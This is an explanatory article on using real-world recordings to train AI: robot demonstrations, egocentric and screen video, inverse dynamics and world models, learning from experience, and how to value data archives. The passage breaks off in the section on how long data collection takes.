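# Real-world data for training AI: robots, vehicles, computer logs, laboratory instruments and sensors

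## What real-world data is and why AI developers want it

Real-world data consists of records that sensors, machines or software make while something happens. Examples include the joint angles of a robot arm, video from a camera on a cleaner's cap, the steering log of a car, the clicks of a bookkeeper closing the month's accounts, the output of a DNA sequencer and the hourly readings of a weather station. The term excludes text that people write for others to read, although the leading AI models get most of their abilities from such text. A source that keeps producing new records for as long as it operates, such as a vehicle fleet or a weather network, is a data stream.

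AI developers want real-world data for two main reasons: public text may run short, and much of what people can do has never been written down. The second reason is stronger.

### How a model learns from examples

An AI model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Developers train it by giving it an example, comparing its output with the right answer, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this many millions of times, one example after another, so the model learns without anyone writing its rules by hand. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the first layers of an image model might learn to detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects.

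A language model is trained on stretches of text, and the right answer is whatever text comes next. A robot's training example can be a camera image, paired with the movement a skilled operator made at that instant as the right answer. The image is the observation, meaning what the system could see at a given moment, and the movement is the action, meaning what the operator did next. The assessment of real-world data depends heavily on whether a record contains both.

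Before training, software cuts the material into small units called tokens. In text, a token is a word or part of one. *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of research by the institute Epoch AI, uses the rule of thumb that one token corresponds to about 0.8 English words. Pictures and video have no such natural unit. Epoch AI assumes that one image, or one second of video, equals roughly 30 text tokens, while others count pictures or clips, and Our World in Data (2026) warns that no universal unit exists. Whether a video archive is "larger" than a text archive therefore depends on the convention used to measure them.

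Training usually has two stages. In pre-training, the model learns from a very large, mixed collection of data. Post-training then fits the model to particular tasks with smaller, more specialised material, such as worked coding problems or examples of helpful answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that since early 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when models are used. Developers can use real-world data at either stage. For example, a developer might pre-train on a large amount of loosely sorted video and then post-train on a small set of carefully recorded tasks.

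The most expensive models are frontier systems, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Developing one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, by the same report's estimate. A controller that only loads dishwashers is not a frontier system, however well it does the job. Data that is essential for one of these kinds of system may be of little use for the other.

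### Three records of one dishwasher

A video of a person loading a dishwasher is a passive recording, which contains observations but no logged actions. The camera records the plate moving from the counter to the rack, but it does not measure how hard the fingers pressed or through what angles the wrist turned. Such footage is comparatively cheap because people load dishwashers anyway. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that the startup Shift offered to clean New York City apartments for free, using cleaners who wore cameras under the brims of their caps, and planned to sell the recordings to robotics companies. First-person footage of this kind is called egocentric video. A robot developer who buys it still has to recover the missing actions, for instance with an inverse dynamics model, which infers the action between two observations. The developer also has to adapt those actions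 from one embodiment, a human hand, to another, such as a two-fingered gripper.

In teleoperation, a person controls a robot as it does a task. This produces a demonstration, a record of the task being done that includes both observations and actions. In *Coordinated Humanoid Manipulation with Choice Policies*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2025) used teleoperation to have a robot load a dishwasher at UC Berkeley. The operator moves a virtual-reality controller, and the robot's arm follows. Some buttons close the fingers, and another makes the robot's head track the active hand so that its camera can see whether the plate lines up with the rack. At every step, the record pairs the camera image and the robot's joint positions with the operator's command.

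Learning from these pairs is simple in principle. Training reduces the squared distance ‖π(*o*) − *a*‖² across all the demonstrations, where *o* is an observation, *a* is the operator's action and π(*o*) is the action the model outputs. But people rarely make the same movement twice. If there are two good ways to bring a plate to the rack, a model trained this way tends towards their average, which may not work. Qi and colleagues instead used a network that generates several candidate movements and scores them, and it outperformed two standard methods on the robot. New operators typically needed less than ten minutes of practice. Even so, each minute of demonstration occupies one person and one expensive machine for a minute, which is a large part of why demonstrations are scarce.

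In the last version, the robot loads the dishwasher by itself, and some plates go in while others slip. A record of these attempts and their results is experience, which Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, define as data that an agent generates by interacting with its environment. Unlike polished demonstrations, it includes failures, and it does not limit the model to a human operator's skill. Silver and Sutton expect experience eventually to dwarf the human data used in today's systems. They cite AlphaProof, a mathematical program that started from around a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker.

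Trial and error is harder for a robot in a kitchen, however, because its attempts can't be checked as quickly and reliably as a proof checker checks a proof, and broken plates cost money. A model also needs some competence before it can learn much from its own attempts. Understanding AI illustrates this with a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot had to hammer a nail. When the researchers rewarded only complete success, the robot never learned the task. With additional rewards for intermediate steps, it took 50 hours of training, and with 25 human demonstrations, it took about six. Demonstrations and experience therefore work better together than either does alone.

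### What more data buys

A buyer who has to choose between 1,000 and 10,000 hours of recordings needs to know what the extra 9,000 would be worth. Researchers answer such questions with a scaling law, a formula that they fit to a series of training runs and that relates a model's error to the amount of data, the size of the model or the computation. For data alone the general form is:

**error = floor + constant × (amount of data)^(−exponent)**

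The floor is the error that more of this data cannot remove. The exponent sets how fast the rest shrinks as data is added. With an invented exponent of 0.3, ten times as much data halves the removable part of the error, because ten to the power of −0.3 is about 0.5. If 1,000 hours of data give an error of 2.0, of which 1.0 is floor, then 10,000 hours give 1.5 and 100,000 hours give 1.25. The first 9,000 additional hours reduce the error by 0.5, and the next 90,000 reduce it by 0.25.

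Real exponents differ between tasks and kinds of data, and only experiments can establish them. The formula also leaves out the size of the model. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the common version for language models as *E* + *AN*^(−α) + *BD*^(−β), where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. For a model of fixed size, the middle term is constant and so forms part of the floor. A larger model can therefore lower the floor, which adding data cannot do.

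The common version of the formula also assumes that no data is repeated. Developers who run short can train on the same data again, and research reviewed in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) found that training on the same text up to four times barely reduces quality. After that, the benefit of each further pass falls quickly. Xu and colleagues trained models of 72 million to 1.4 billion weights repeatedly on small datasets and found that a shortage of data hurt larger models more, whereas the formula implies that it hurts all sizes equally. They tested only text and code, but if the pattern holds for robot data, it would be a problem for anyone who wants to train a large robot model on a few thousand hours of demonstrations.

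A better training method can partly make up for having less data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) describes a training recipe, developed in experiments with 200 million tokens of web text, that needs an estimated 20% or so of the data the standard recipe would need for the same result. The number of hours of data a seller offers is therefore a weak guide to its value unless the buyer also knows the model and the training method.

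### How much text is left

The best-known estimate of the remaining supply comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI, who put the effective stock of public human-written text at around 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected language models to use up the whole stock between 2026 and 2032.

The calculation starts from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages. Villalobos and colleagues multiplied this by some 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and divided by four bytes per token. After allowing for the uncertainty in each term, they estimated about 510 trillion tokens. They then adjusted this down, because only 10% to 40% of web text seems worth training on once duplicates are removed, and up, because a model can train on each remaining token several times.

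In 2022, Epoch AI forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2024, based on a stock of about 10 trillion tokens. Its estimate of the stock later grew thirtyfold, largely because other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages can outperform books and scientific papers as training material, and that repeating data does little harm. Little of the increase came from new writing, and similar findings could change the estimate again. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 study commissioned by Google DeepMind, kept the range unchanged and added that training runs could exhaust the stock before 2030.

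Demand is the more dependable half of the argument. *AI in 2030* puts the growth of language models' training sets at 2.7-fold a year. *Pre-training under infinite compute* cites annual growth of only 3% in web text, compared with a fourfold annual increase in the computation developers use for pre-training.

A shortage of training data explains why developers are looking for new sources, but it doesn't show that robot logs or sensor readings will fill the gap. It is also poor evidence that any particular archive is worth buying. Epoch AI identifies other possible sources. Ordinary images and video could enlarge the public stock tenfold or more, under existing conventions for counting them. Models can also generate their own training material wherever a computer can check the answer. *AI in 2030* cites an estimate that one reasoning model, DeepSeek R1, turned tens of millions of human-written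 tokens into trillions of generated ones. Epoch AI also said in 2024 that it had counted only text partly because astronomical and other scientific data had not proved useful for training language models.

### What text barely records

The better argument for real-world data is that it contains information that written descriptions can leave out, such as force. The instruction "push the plug in until it clicks" doesn't include a measurement of how hard to push. Davison's *The data gap that's holding back robotics* describes RH20T, a collection of more than 110,000 robot sequences covering tasks such as plugging in USB cables and cutting vegetables. Its makers recorded force, touch and sound as well as images because, as project leader Hao-Shu Fang argues, vision alone cannot reveal the physical dynamics that a robot has to master.

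Written instructions also leave out fine timing. A recipe gives the order of the steps and perhaps how many minutes each takes, but the walking controller in Qi and colleagues' robot runs 100 times a second. No written source contains instructions at that resolution, and nobody would have had a reason to write them.

The web is full of software manuals, but they cover the intended steps and seldom show what the screen looks like after a wrong click or how an experienced user recovers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which draws on evidence from before December 2025, lists unfamiliar interfaces among the things AI systems still struggled with. Developers now build agents that operate a computer through the same screen, mouse and keyboard as a person, and logs of people using computers this way are the closest thing to a demonstration.

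The clearest success with real-world data so far is AlphaFold, a specialised model that predicts protein structures. It depended on existing databases of structures that scientists had determined by laboratory experiment. *AI in 2030* concludes from this case that specialist data tends to be crucial when there is no reason to expect a model to acquire the ability from other data, and when collecting the data takes special knowledge, skills or equipment. Some physical skills don't meet the first condition, because a model can learn them in simulation. Understanding AI reported that Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, trained a walking model by trial and error in a simulator, and that the physical robot could then walk using that model.

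Anyone with a web crawler could gather public text, but most of the records in the table below are held by whoever owns the machine, employs the worker or runs the service. A developer who wants them has to collect them, pay for them or already run a business that produces them. The information in the third column affects how directly a model can learn to act from the record, and the entries describe the usual case.

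| Source | What is recorded | Are actions included? | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | Camera images, joint positions, sometimes force and touch | Yes, as commands to the joints or gripper | Robotics companies, data-collection firms, university laboratories |
| People filmed at work | Egocentric video, sometimes with sound or hand tracking | No, unless the worker wears gloves or other sensors | Data-collection firms and their customers, research groups |
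| Vehicles | Camera images, sometimes radar or laser scans, speed and position | Yes, as steering, braking and acceleration | Carmakers, robotaxi and fleet operators |
| Computers | Screen images, application events, text on the screen | Yes, if the software logs clicks and keystrokes; no, if it only films the screen | Employers, software companies, AI developers |
| Laboratory instruments | Spectra, gene sequences, microscope images, other measurements | In part: settings and procedures are often in separate notes | Universities, drug and materials companies, public databases |
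| Sensor networks | Temperature, pressure, vibration, flow, satellite readings | Rarely in weather networks; more often in factories, where control systems log their commands | Weather and space agencies, utilities, industrial operators |

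## How a recording becomes something a model can learn from

A developer can train a model on recordings in four main ways. The model can copy the actions in the recordings. If the recordings lack actions, a second model can infer them first. The developer can also train the model to predict what happens next, or let it act and learn from the results. The choice depends mainly on whether the recordings include actions and whether the model's mistakes would be acceptable. Many projects combine two or more of these methods.

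### Copying logged actions

Imitation, also called behavioural cloning, needs recordings with logged actions. The dishwasher robot learned this way, by reducing the squared distance between its movements and the operator's. For keypresses, training can instead minimise −log π(*a*ₜ | *o*₁, …, *o*ₜ), which is small when the model gives a high probability to the key the person pressed. The model receives observations only up to the current moment *t*, because it will have no later ones when it is in use.

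The main obstacle is the cost of the recordings. AgentNet, a collection of 22,000 computer tasks, took six months to annotate and cost more than $32,000, or about $1.45 per task, according to *Watch and Learn* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025). Imitation is a good choice when a developer already has logs from the machine the model will control and the people in those logs do the job well enough, since the model learns their bad habits along with their skills.

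### Inferring missing actions

A video of someone using a computer shows the results of their clicks and keypresses but doesn't list the actions themselves. Text doesn't have this problem because, as OpenAI points out, its "action labels" are simply the next words.

An inverse dynamics model can often supply the missing actions, because inferring them from a recording is easier than imitation. It estimates *p*(*a*ₜ | *o*₁, …, *o*_T), where *T* is the end of the clip, so it can use observations from after the action as well as before. If a video game's view suddenly rises, the player has probably just pressed the jump key. To predict the jump in advance, a model would have to infer what the player intended.

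Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, used this difference to train a model at OpenAI to play the building game Minecraft:

1. Contractors played the game while software recorded the screen, the keys and the mouse. This produced 1,962 hours of labelled play.
2. The team trained an inverse dynamics model on these recordings. On labelled play that it had not seen before, the model identified keypresses with 90.6% accuracy and explained 97% of the variation in mouse movements.
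3. The team found about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video online and kept the 70,000 hours that suited the purpose.
4. The inverse dynamics model labelled all of this video. At 20 frames per second, that comes to about five billion frames.
5. A new model with half a billion weights learned to imitate the labelled video, which took about nine days on 720 processors.

The new model could chop down trees and turn the wood into a crafting table, which a skilled player does in about 50 seconds, but it made only 0.19 tables per hour of play, compared with the contractors' 5.44. After further training on recordings of contractors building houses, it did much better and began to make stone tools. When Baker and colleagues varied the amount of video in the first stage, only the model trained on the full 70,000 hours went on to make stone tools.

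The labelled set could have been much smaller. In a test on a subset of the videos, the imitating model improved as the inverse dynamics model's labelled data grew to 100 hours, but hardly improved after that. Baker and colleagues put the cost of the contractor data the method needs at about $2,000, and estimated that labelling as much play as they had found online would have cost millions.

Minecraft suits this method unusually well, though, because the contractors used the same keys and mouse as the players in the videos, and most actions immediately change the screen. Ordinary software suits it less well. On 44 hand-checked clips of office work on Macs, p(doom)'s *Inverse Dynamics Model for Action-Annotating Screencasts* scored 0.86 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses actions or invents them. It got the direction of mouse movements almost exactly right but was much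 less reliable on their length. Its makers warn that it can miss or invent actions that leave no visible trace. Copying a paragraph with a keyboard shortcut, for instance, may change nothing on the screen. Force is similarly hard to judge from videos of hands, since a firm grip and a loose one can look the same.

A program can generate the small labelled set instead of people. Song and colleagues had one click and type on live web pages, which produced about 600,000 examples of a screen, an action and the screen that followed. They trained an inverse dynamics model on these examples and used it to label 53,125 tutorial videos. Training existing models on the labelled videos raised their scores by up to 11 percentage points on OSWorld, a test of computer use. FDM-1 and VideoAgentTrek, covered in the later section on recordings of people using computers, also infer actions from screen video.

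This method suits a developer who has far more video than logs, if the actions are visible in the video and someone can record a labelled sample under the same conditions. Before paying for a large archive, the developer can cheaply check whether the conditions match by labelling a few hours of the archive by hand and comparing those labels with the model's.

Developers who have no labels, or whose video shows many different bodies with no controls in common, can train a model to create its own codes for actions, known as latent actions. One network takes two consecutive frames and summarises the change as a short code, say one of 16 symbols. A second network receives only the first frame and the code, and is trained to reproduce the second frame. The code is too short to describe the whole picture, so training pushes it to carry what the first frame doesn't show. In video of a robot gripper,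 one symbol might come to mean "move left" and another "close".

A model can then learn which code to choose in each situation, but a robot can't execute a code. Baker and colleagues describe an early version by Edwards and others that used a small amount of interaction with the environment to match the codes to real actions. Latent actions therefore delay and reduce the need for action data, but don't remove it. Unlike a logged action, a code may also mistakenly describe some other change in the picture, such as one caused by a shaking camera or a passing cat.

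### Predicting what happens next

A model can also learn from video that has no record of the actions taken, by predicting parts of the video that the developer has hidden. This teaches it some of how objects look and move. If the developer then trains it on a modest number of recordings that include actions, it can become a world model, which predicts what will be observed next, usually given an action. A robot can use a world model to compare possible movements before making one.

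Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained a model at Meta on more than one million hours of internet video and less than 62 hours of robot data. In the first stage, they hid patches of each video and trained a network to predict a summary of the missing parts, which is a list of numbers that a second network computes from the full video. They had the network predict summaries rather than pixels because many details in a video, such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree, are unpredictable and irrelevant.

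In the second stage, Assran and colleagues froze the video network and trained another network to predict the summary of the next frame from the current frame, the position of a robot arm and its next movement. The robot data came from Droid, a public collection of recordings of teleoperated robots. The researchers calculated each action as the change in seven numbers between frames: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for how far it was open. This meant they didn't need logged commands.

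The robot receives a picture of the goal. The software samples 800 possible movements, predicts the result of each, and concentrates its next samples around those whose predicted results are closest to the goal. After ten rounds, the robot makes the best movement, takes a new picture and starts again. Assran and colleagues tested this on robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data, with ten attempts per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a vision-language-action model (VLA), meaning one that takes images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. In this test, Octo received pictures of the goal instead of an instruction. It had learned by imitation from over a million robot recordings, and the team trained it further on all of Droid.

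| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 with robot data |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

These results suggest that passive video can replace a good deal of robot data in simple tasks. They don't show how much of the advantage came from the video, because the two systems also differ in design and in how they choose actions. The tasks were also easier than they sound. For picking and placing, the robot received two intermediate pictures as well as the final one. The team also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked, and each movement took 16 seconds to plan.

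*V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) kept the robot data but trained the video network to also represent the visible parts of a picture accurately. The network's distance estimates improved considerably. In the robot test, success at grasping a cup rose from 60% to 70% with the same planning method, and to 80% when the software planned eight steps ahead. Success at picking and placing stayed at 80%. Each task had ten attempts, so the gain in grasping is two more successes, which could easily be luck. At Apple, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the training in a different way and reported a larger difference. A robot world model succeeded 89% of the time with their video network, against 66% with V-JEPA 2. Changes in training may therefore let a developer get more from an existing video archive without recording more.

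Learning to predict can also prepare a model for imitation. In *Scaling GUI Agents with Visual State Transitions*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) first trained a model to predict the next screen from an action and to infer the action from two screens. They then trained it on demonstrations as usual. The first stage raised average success by 2.3 to 6.2 percentage points on a desktop test, but by less than one point on two phone tests. The team made most of the examples for the first stage by cutting up demonstrations it already had, so the improvement required little new data.

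Prediction is the natural choice for a large collection of passive recordings with few actions. It also suits sensor networks such as weather stations, where there are no actions to record and the goal is a forecast. A model trained this way still needs some recordings that connect actions with their effects before it can control a machine.

### Learning from the model's own attempts

In reinforcement learning, a model acts and receives a score for the result, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring actions more likely. The developer needs a place where the model can fail without much damage or expense, a way to return to the starting position, and a score that reflects what the developer wants. A simulator can provide the first two for some tasks, as a later section discusses.

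As in the hammering experiment, the model needs some skill before reinforcement learning begins. In Minecraft, collecting a single log while already facing a tree takes 60 consecutive attack actions. If a random player attacks half the time, its chance of doing this is one in 2⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion. When Baker and colleagues started reinforcement learning with random weights, the model never learned to collect logs reliably. They also trained a model that had first imitated online video, and then a narrower set of videos about the early game. After reinforcement learning, it made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games, compared with 12% for human players. It made an iron pickaxe, an earlier step in the task, in more than 80% of games, compared with 57% for the human players.

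This required about 1.3 million games, or more than 20 years of continuous play. The team also had to penalise the model for drifting too far from what it had learned by imitation. Without the penalty, it forgot later skills while practising earlier ones, and progress stopped after 100,000 games.

Silver and Sutton expect such experience to outgrow human records partly because they believe that in mathematics, coding and science, the knowledge that models can extract from human data "is rapidly approaching a limit" (quoted in Crouse, 2025, *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*). A model that acts for itself can keep producing new data while it runs, and the data can become more advanced as the model improves. Silver and Sutton also propose basing scores on measurements of the world, such as a user's heart rate or the level of carbon dioxide, so that a human judge's opinion doesn't limit what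 the model can learn. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* connects the argument to Sutton's 2019 essay, which claimed that the biggest advances in AI had come from general learning methods and large amounts of computation, with little built-in human knowledge.

The argument is weaker for physical work than for mathematics, because a single robot would need 20 years to get 20 years of practice. Even if models' own experience eventually provides more data than human records do, the Minecraft results suggest that developers will still want those records to get a model started. A few hundred good demonstrations could be worth more if the developer can then have the model practice.

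### Preparing the recordings

Images and actions often come from devices with separate clocks, so they have to be aligned in time before training. If software takes five screenshots a second and the mouse log runs 0.3 seconds late, a click that opens a menu may be paired with a screenshot in which the menu is already open, and the model then learns to click too late. p(doom) assigns each action in its screen recordings to the last frame before the action's effect appears. The safest approach is to time both streams with one clock. Otherwise, the person recording can create an event at the start that appears in both streams, such as a tap that a camera and a force sensor both record, and repeat it at the end to check whether the clocks have drifted.

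Filtering removes unsuitable material. Baker and colleagues rejected videos with logos or the player's face over the picture, and videos from other devices or game modes. Contractors sorted 8,800 images into clean and unclean, and a model trained on these images filtered the rest. What counts as unsuitable depends on the training method. A recording of a robot dropping a cup is a bad example to imitate but useful for training a world model. Assran and colleagues kept failed attempts in their robot data.

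Selecting recordings carefully can improve a model as much as adding more of them. When Assran and colleagues trained a model on a selected part of a large YouTube collection, its average score on six recognition tests was 1.4 points higher than with the whole collection. Increasing another training set from 2 million to 22 million videos added 1.0 point. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of selection, because the team chose YouTube scenes that resembled the training material of several datasets, three of which also supplied tests.

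Duplicates waste computation and can make a model look better than it is. If copies of the same clip are in both the training set and the test set, the model can score well by memorizing it. Near-duplicates within a recording are easier to overlook. If a robot waits for ten seconds while a camera records it at 30 frames per second, the result is 300 almost identical examples of doing nothing. A model trained on many such pauses may learn to stay still.

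Segmenting divides long recordings into usable pieces. EPIC-KITCHENS-100, which Assran and colleagues used to test their model, contains 100 hours of first-person cooking video. Its annotations mark the start and end of each action and label it with a verb and a noun, such as "wash sink". For their robot data, Assran and colleagues used four-second clips and discarded shorter recordings, which left them with under 62 hours. In the Minecraft project, only about a quarter of the hours remained after preparation. Buyers should therefore ask how many hours of a dataset remain after this step.

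Text descriptions allow a model to follow instructions. The main Minecraft model couldn't follow them because it had learned only from images and actions. Adding transcripts of what players said in the videos made it respond to instructions, but only weakly. Song and colleagues used the titles of tutorial videos as provisional task descriptions. This takes little work, but a title describes the whole video, not its individual steps.

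### Compounding error

A model trained by imitation can do well on recordings and still fail in use. Demonstrators rarely make serious mistakes, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover from one. If a robot moves a plate slightly too far to the left, it ends up in a situation slightly different from those in the recordings and is more likely to make another mistake, which makes the next situation more different still.

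Ross and Bagnell analysed this problem in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Suppose that a task has *T* steps, that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that the model chooses a wrong action with probability ε in situations from the demonstrations. Then:

**expected cost of the model ≤ expected cost of the demonstrator + *T*²ε**

One factor of *T* appears because the first mistake can happen at any of *T* steps, and the other because its effects can last up to *T* more steps.

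If a robot has a 1% chance of error at each step of a 50-step task and recovers immediately from every mistake, it makes 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 wrong moves on average. If it never recovers, it has a 39% chance of going wrong, since 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39, and it spends about 11 of the 50 steps off course on average. Ross and Bagnell's upper bound is 25. For a 100-step task, the average without recovery rises to about 37, so doubling the task's length more than triples the number of steps off course.

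A model with this problem typically has low error on unseen demonstrations, but its success rate falls sharply as tasks get longer. In videos, its failures tend to start with a small deviation that grows. More demonstrations of perfect work help only by lowering ε, which is an inefficient way to solve the problem.

A better remedy is to collect data on the situations that the model's own actions lead to. In DAgger, a method Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, the model performs the task, an expert supplies the right action for each situation it reached, and the developer adds these examples to the training set and repeats the process. If the model also has an error rate of 1% in those situations, and each mistake takes at most three steps to correct, corrections take an average of at most about 50 × 0.01 × 3 = 1.5 steps over a 50-step task. Developers can also ask demonstrators to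 start from awkward positions and recover. Sellers may have edited such recoveries out as mistakes, so a buyer should check whether a dataset contains them.

World models have a related weakness. Assran and colleagues found that their model's predictions became less accurate the further ahead it predicted, because each prediction builds on the last. They trained the model to predict two steps in a row from its own output, and had the robot take a new picture after every movement.

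### Causal confusion

A model can also learn to respond to an effect of an action instead of its cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose camera can see a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Braking lasts for many frames, so in the recordings the light almost always predicts that the driver will keep braking. A model can get nearly every frame right by braking when the light is on, while ignoring pedestrians. When that model drives, the light stays off because nobody has braked, so the car doesn't stop.

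An extra input is probably misleading a model if it keeps error on unseen recordings low, or lowers it further, but makes the model perform worse in use. De Haan and colleagues showed this in video games and simulated control tasks by adding the player's previous action to what the model could see. More recordings of the same kind don't help, because the extra input predicts the action just as well in all of them. A mouse log that runs late causes a similar problem, because the screen then shows the effect of a click before the model has to choose it.

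Such a clue can be useful or harmful, depending on what the model is for. An inverse dynamics model that labels old video can use the dashboard light as evidence that the driver braked, but the developer should hide the light from a model that will drive.

The input causing the problem is often harder to identify. De Haan and colleagues therefore trained one model that could work with many subsets of its inputs, then found the right subset by letting the model act for a few trials or by asking an expert what to do in selected situations. This requires a working system or a willing expert, and an archive of recordings alone provides neither.

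## Working out how much a data source holds

A seller who offers 100,000 hours of recordings is usually quoting how long its cameras or robots were running. A buyer needs a smaller number:

**effective hours = raw hours × usable share × share that is new**

The usable share is the fraction of hours that survives filtering and suits the buyer's training method. The new share is the fraction of usable hours that adds something not already in the rest of the archive or in the buyer's own data. Davison reports that Scale AI, a large supplier of training data, collected more than 100,000 hours of robotics recordings within a year. If half of 100,000 hours were usable and a fifth of that half were new, the collection would hold 10,000 effective hours. If only a twelfth were usable and the new share stayed the same, it would hold about 1,700. These shares are invented, but halving either one would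 reduce the result as much as halving the raw hours.

### Estimating the two shares

Suppliers' estimates of the usable share of first-person video differ sixfold. Ravi Rajalingam, founder of the annotation company Objectways, told CNN that only about half the footage his contractors submit is usable (Yang, *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*). Albert Causo, head of Hand Plus Robotics in Singapore, says five minutes or less of each hour is usable (*Why the robot data gold rush is on borrowed time*, The Business Times).

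The two men are probably counting different things. Rajalingam was describing what his company can use from its contractors. Causo argues that sight mostly helps a robot find an object, approach it and check whether the task is complete, so he discounts the rest of the hour. A clear video of someone tightening a jar lid might be usable to Rajalingam but of little use to Causo, because it doesn't record the force. The Minecraft project provides a firmer number, though for a different kind of video, with about a quarter of the hours left after filtering.

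A buyer can estimate the usable share of an archive by checking a random sample. If 100 of 200 clips are usable, the share in the whole archive is probably between 43% and 57%. The buyer should draw the sample from many workers and sites, since they can learn little about other kitchens from 200 clips of one.

The share of the data that is new is harder to estimate. Michael Cho, who runs the camera maker Frodobots, told The Business Times that a worker repeating the same action on an assembly line may produce little new information after a few days. If the worker records six hours a day for 20 days, and three days are enough to capture the job, only 18 of the 120 hours, or 15%, are new. Twenty restaurant kitchens filmed for six hours each would also produce 120 hours, with far more variety. The new share also depends on what data the buyer already has. Some suppliers are suspected of reselling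 datasets they had promised to one customer, and a copy adds nothing for a laboratory that already has the original.

The most direct test is to train a small model on a quarter of a sample, then on half, then on all of it, and each time measure the model's error on recordings from places not in the sample. If the error stops falling after the first quarter, more hours of the same kind will probably add little.

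### Converting hours into tokens and actions

The exchange rate between hours of video and tokens can change an archive's apparent size more than 500-fold. Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* describes an archive of 11 million hours of screen recordings. The company's encoder, the software that turns video into tokens, fits almost two hours into one million tokens. The archive therefore holds about 11 million ÷ 2 × 1 million = 5.5 trillion tokens. Other rates give very different totals:

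| Exchange rate | Tokens in 11 million hours |
|---|---|
| 30 tokens per second, Epoch AI's convention | 1.2 trillion |
| 2 hours per million tokens, the company's rounded figure | 5.5 trillion |
| 1 hour 40 minutes per million tokens, the company's more exact figure | 6.6 trillion |
| 1 minute per million tokens, the company's figure for other models | 660 trillion |

The last total is more than twice Epoch AI's central estimate for all public human-written text, and the first is less than a hundredth of it. A better encoder produces fewer tokens from the same archive, which makes the archive look smaller. Token counts for video are therefore useful for estimating the cost of training, but they are a poor measure of what an archive contains unless the counts being compared come from the same encoder.

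The number of recorded actions also matters for a model that has to act. Standard Intelligence had contractors label 40,000 hours, equal to about 0.4% of the size of its archive, and used an inverse dynamics model to infer actions for the rest. A buyer should count labelled and inferred hours separately.

Robot commands are easy to count, but the total can overstate how much a dataset holds. One of Google DeepMind's robot models outputs 50 motor commands a second, according to The Cognitive Revolution's podcast *Gemini Robotics*. That makes 180,000 an hour, most of them nearly identical to the one before. Completed tasks are a better unit. If each task takes five minutes, 10,000 effective hours contain 120,000 demonstrations, and a buyer can ask how many different tasks, objects and rooms they cover.

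### The 100,000-year data gap

*Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025), an editorial in *Science Robotics*, is the best-known attempt to measure the shortage of robot data. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at UC Berkeley, estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large model, while the largest robot dataset reported at the time held about one year of data. He credits the comparison to Kevin Black of the robotics company Physical Intelligence. Goldberg recommends closing the gap with robots that collect data as they work, as the package-sorting robots from Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, already do.

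Goldberg has explained the arithmetic in interviews. He told The Investor's Podcast's *The Real Robotics Timeline w/ Ken Goldberg* (2025) that he assumed a reading speed of 238 words per minute. In A3's *Ken Goldberg* (2025), an interview by a robotics trade association, he said that the training data of Qwen, a large vision-language model, would take 1.2 billion hours to read. The calculation then goes as follows:

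1. At 238 words per minute, 1.2 billion hours is enough to read about 17 trillion words. With 0.8 words per token, that is about 21 trillion tokens.
2. Goldberg treats 10,000 hours as one year, which gives 120,000 years. A year actually has 8,760 hours, so the exact result is 137,000.
3. He rounds this to 100,000 years, or 876 million hours.

He doesn't say how many hours a day the reader reads, but the division only works if it is 24. Someone who read eight hours a day would need 300,000 years for the same 876 million hours, so comparing hours is safer than comparing years.

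Sawtell-Rickson (2026), in *The Scale of Robot Training*, made a similar calculation and got 20,000 years. He assumed a reading speed of 300 words per minute and 1.3 tokens per word, which gave 100 million hours. These figures imply about 2.3 trillion tokens and 5,000 hours of reading a year, or nearly 14 hours a day. If his reader also read nonstop, it would take about 11,400 years.

Goldberg's estimate in hours is almost nine times Sawtell-Rickson's, mostly because it assumes more text. At Goldberg's reading speed, 876 million hours is about 12.5 trillion words, compared with Sawtell-Rickson's 1.8 trillion. Sawtell-Rickson also assumes a faster reading speed, which accounts for the rest of the difference. Both estimates may already be too low for the newest language models. The essay *the sample efficiency black hole* puts their training data at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens,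 and 100 trillion tokens would take Goldberg's reader about 640,000 years. The gap between language data and robot data can therefore grow even while robot developers are collecting data faster than ever.

### How long it would take to collect

Eight hours of teleoperation yield only eight hours of data, as Goldberg points out in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025). A robot used this way for eight hours a day, 300 days a year, would therefore produce at most 2,400 hours of data a year.

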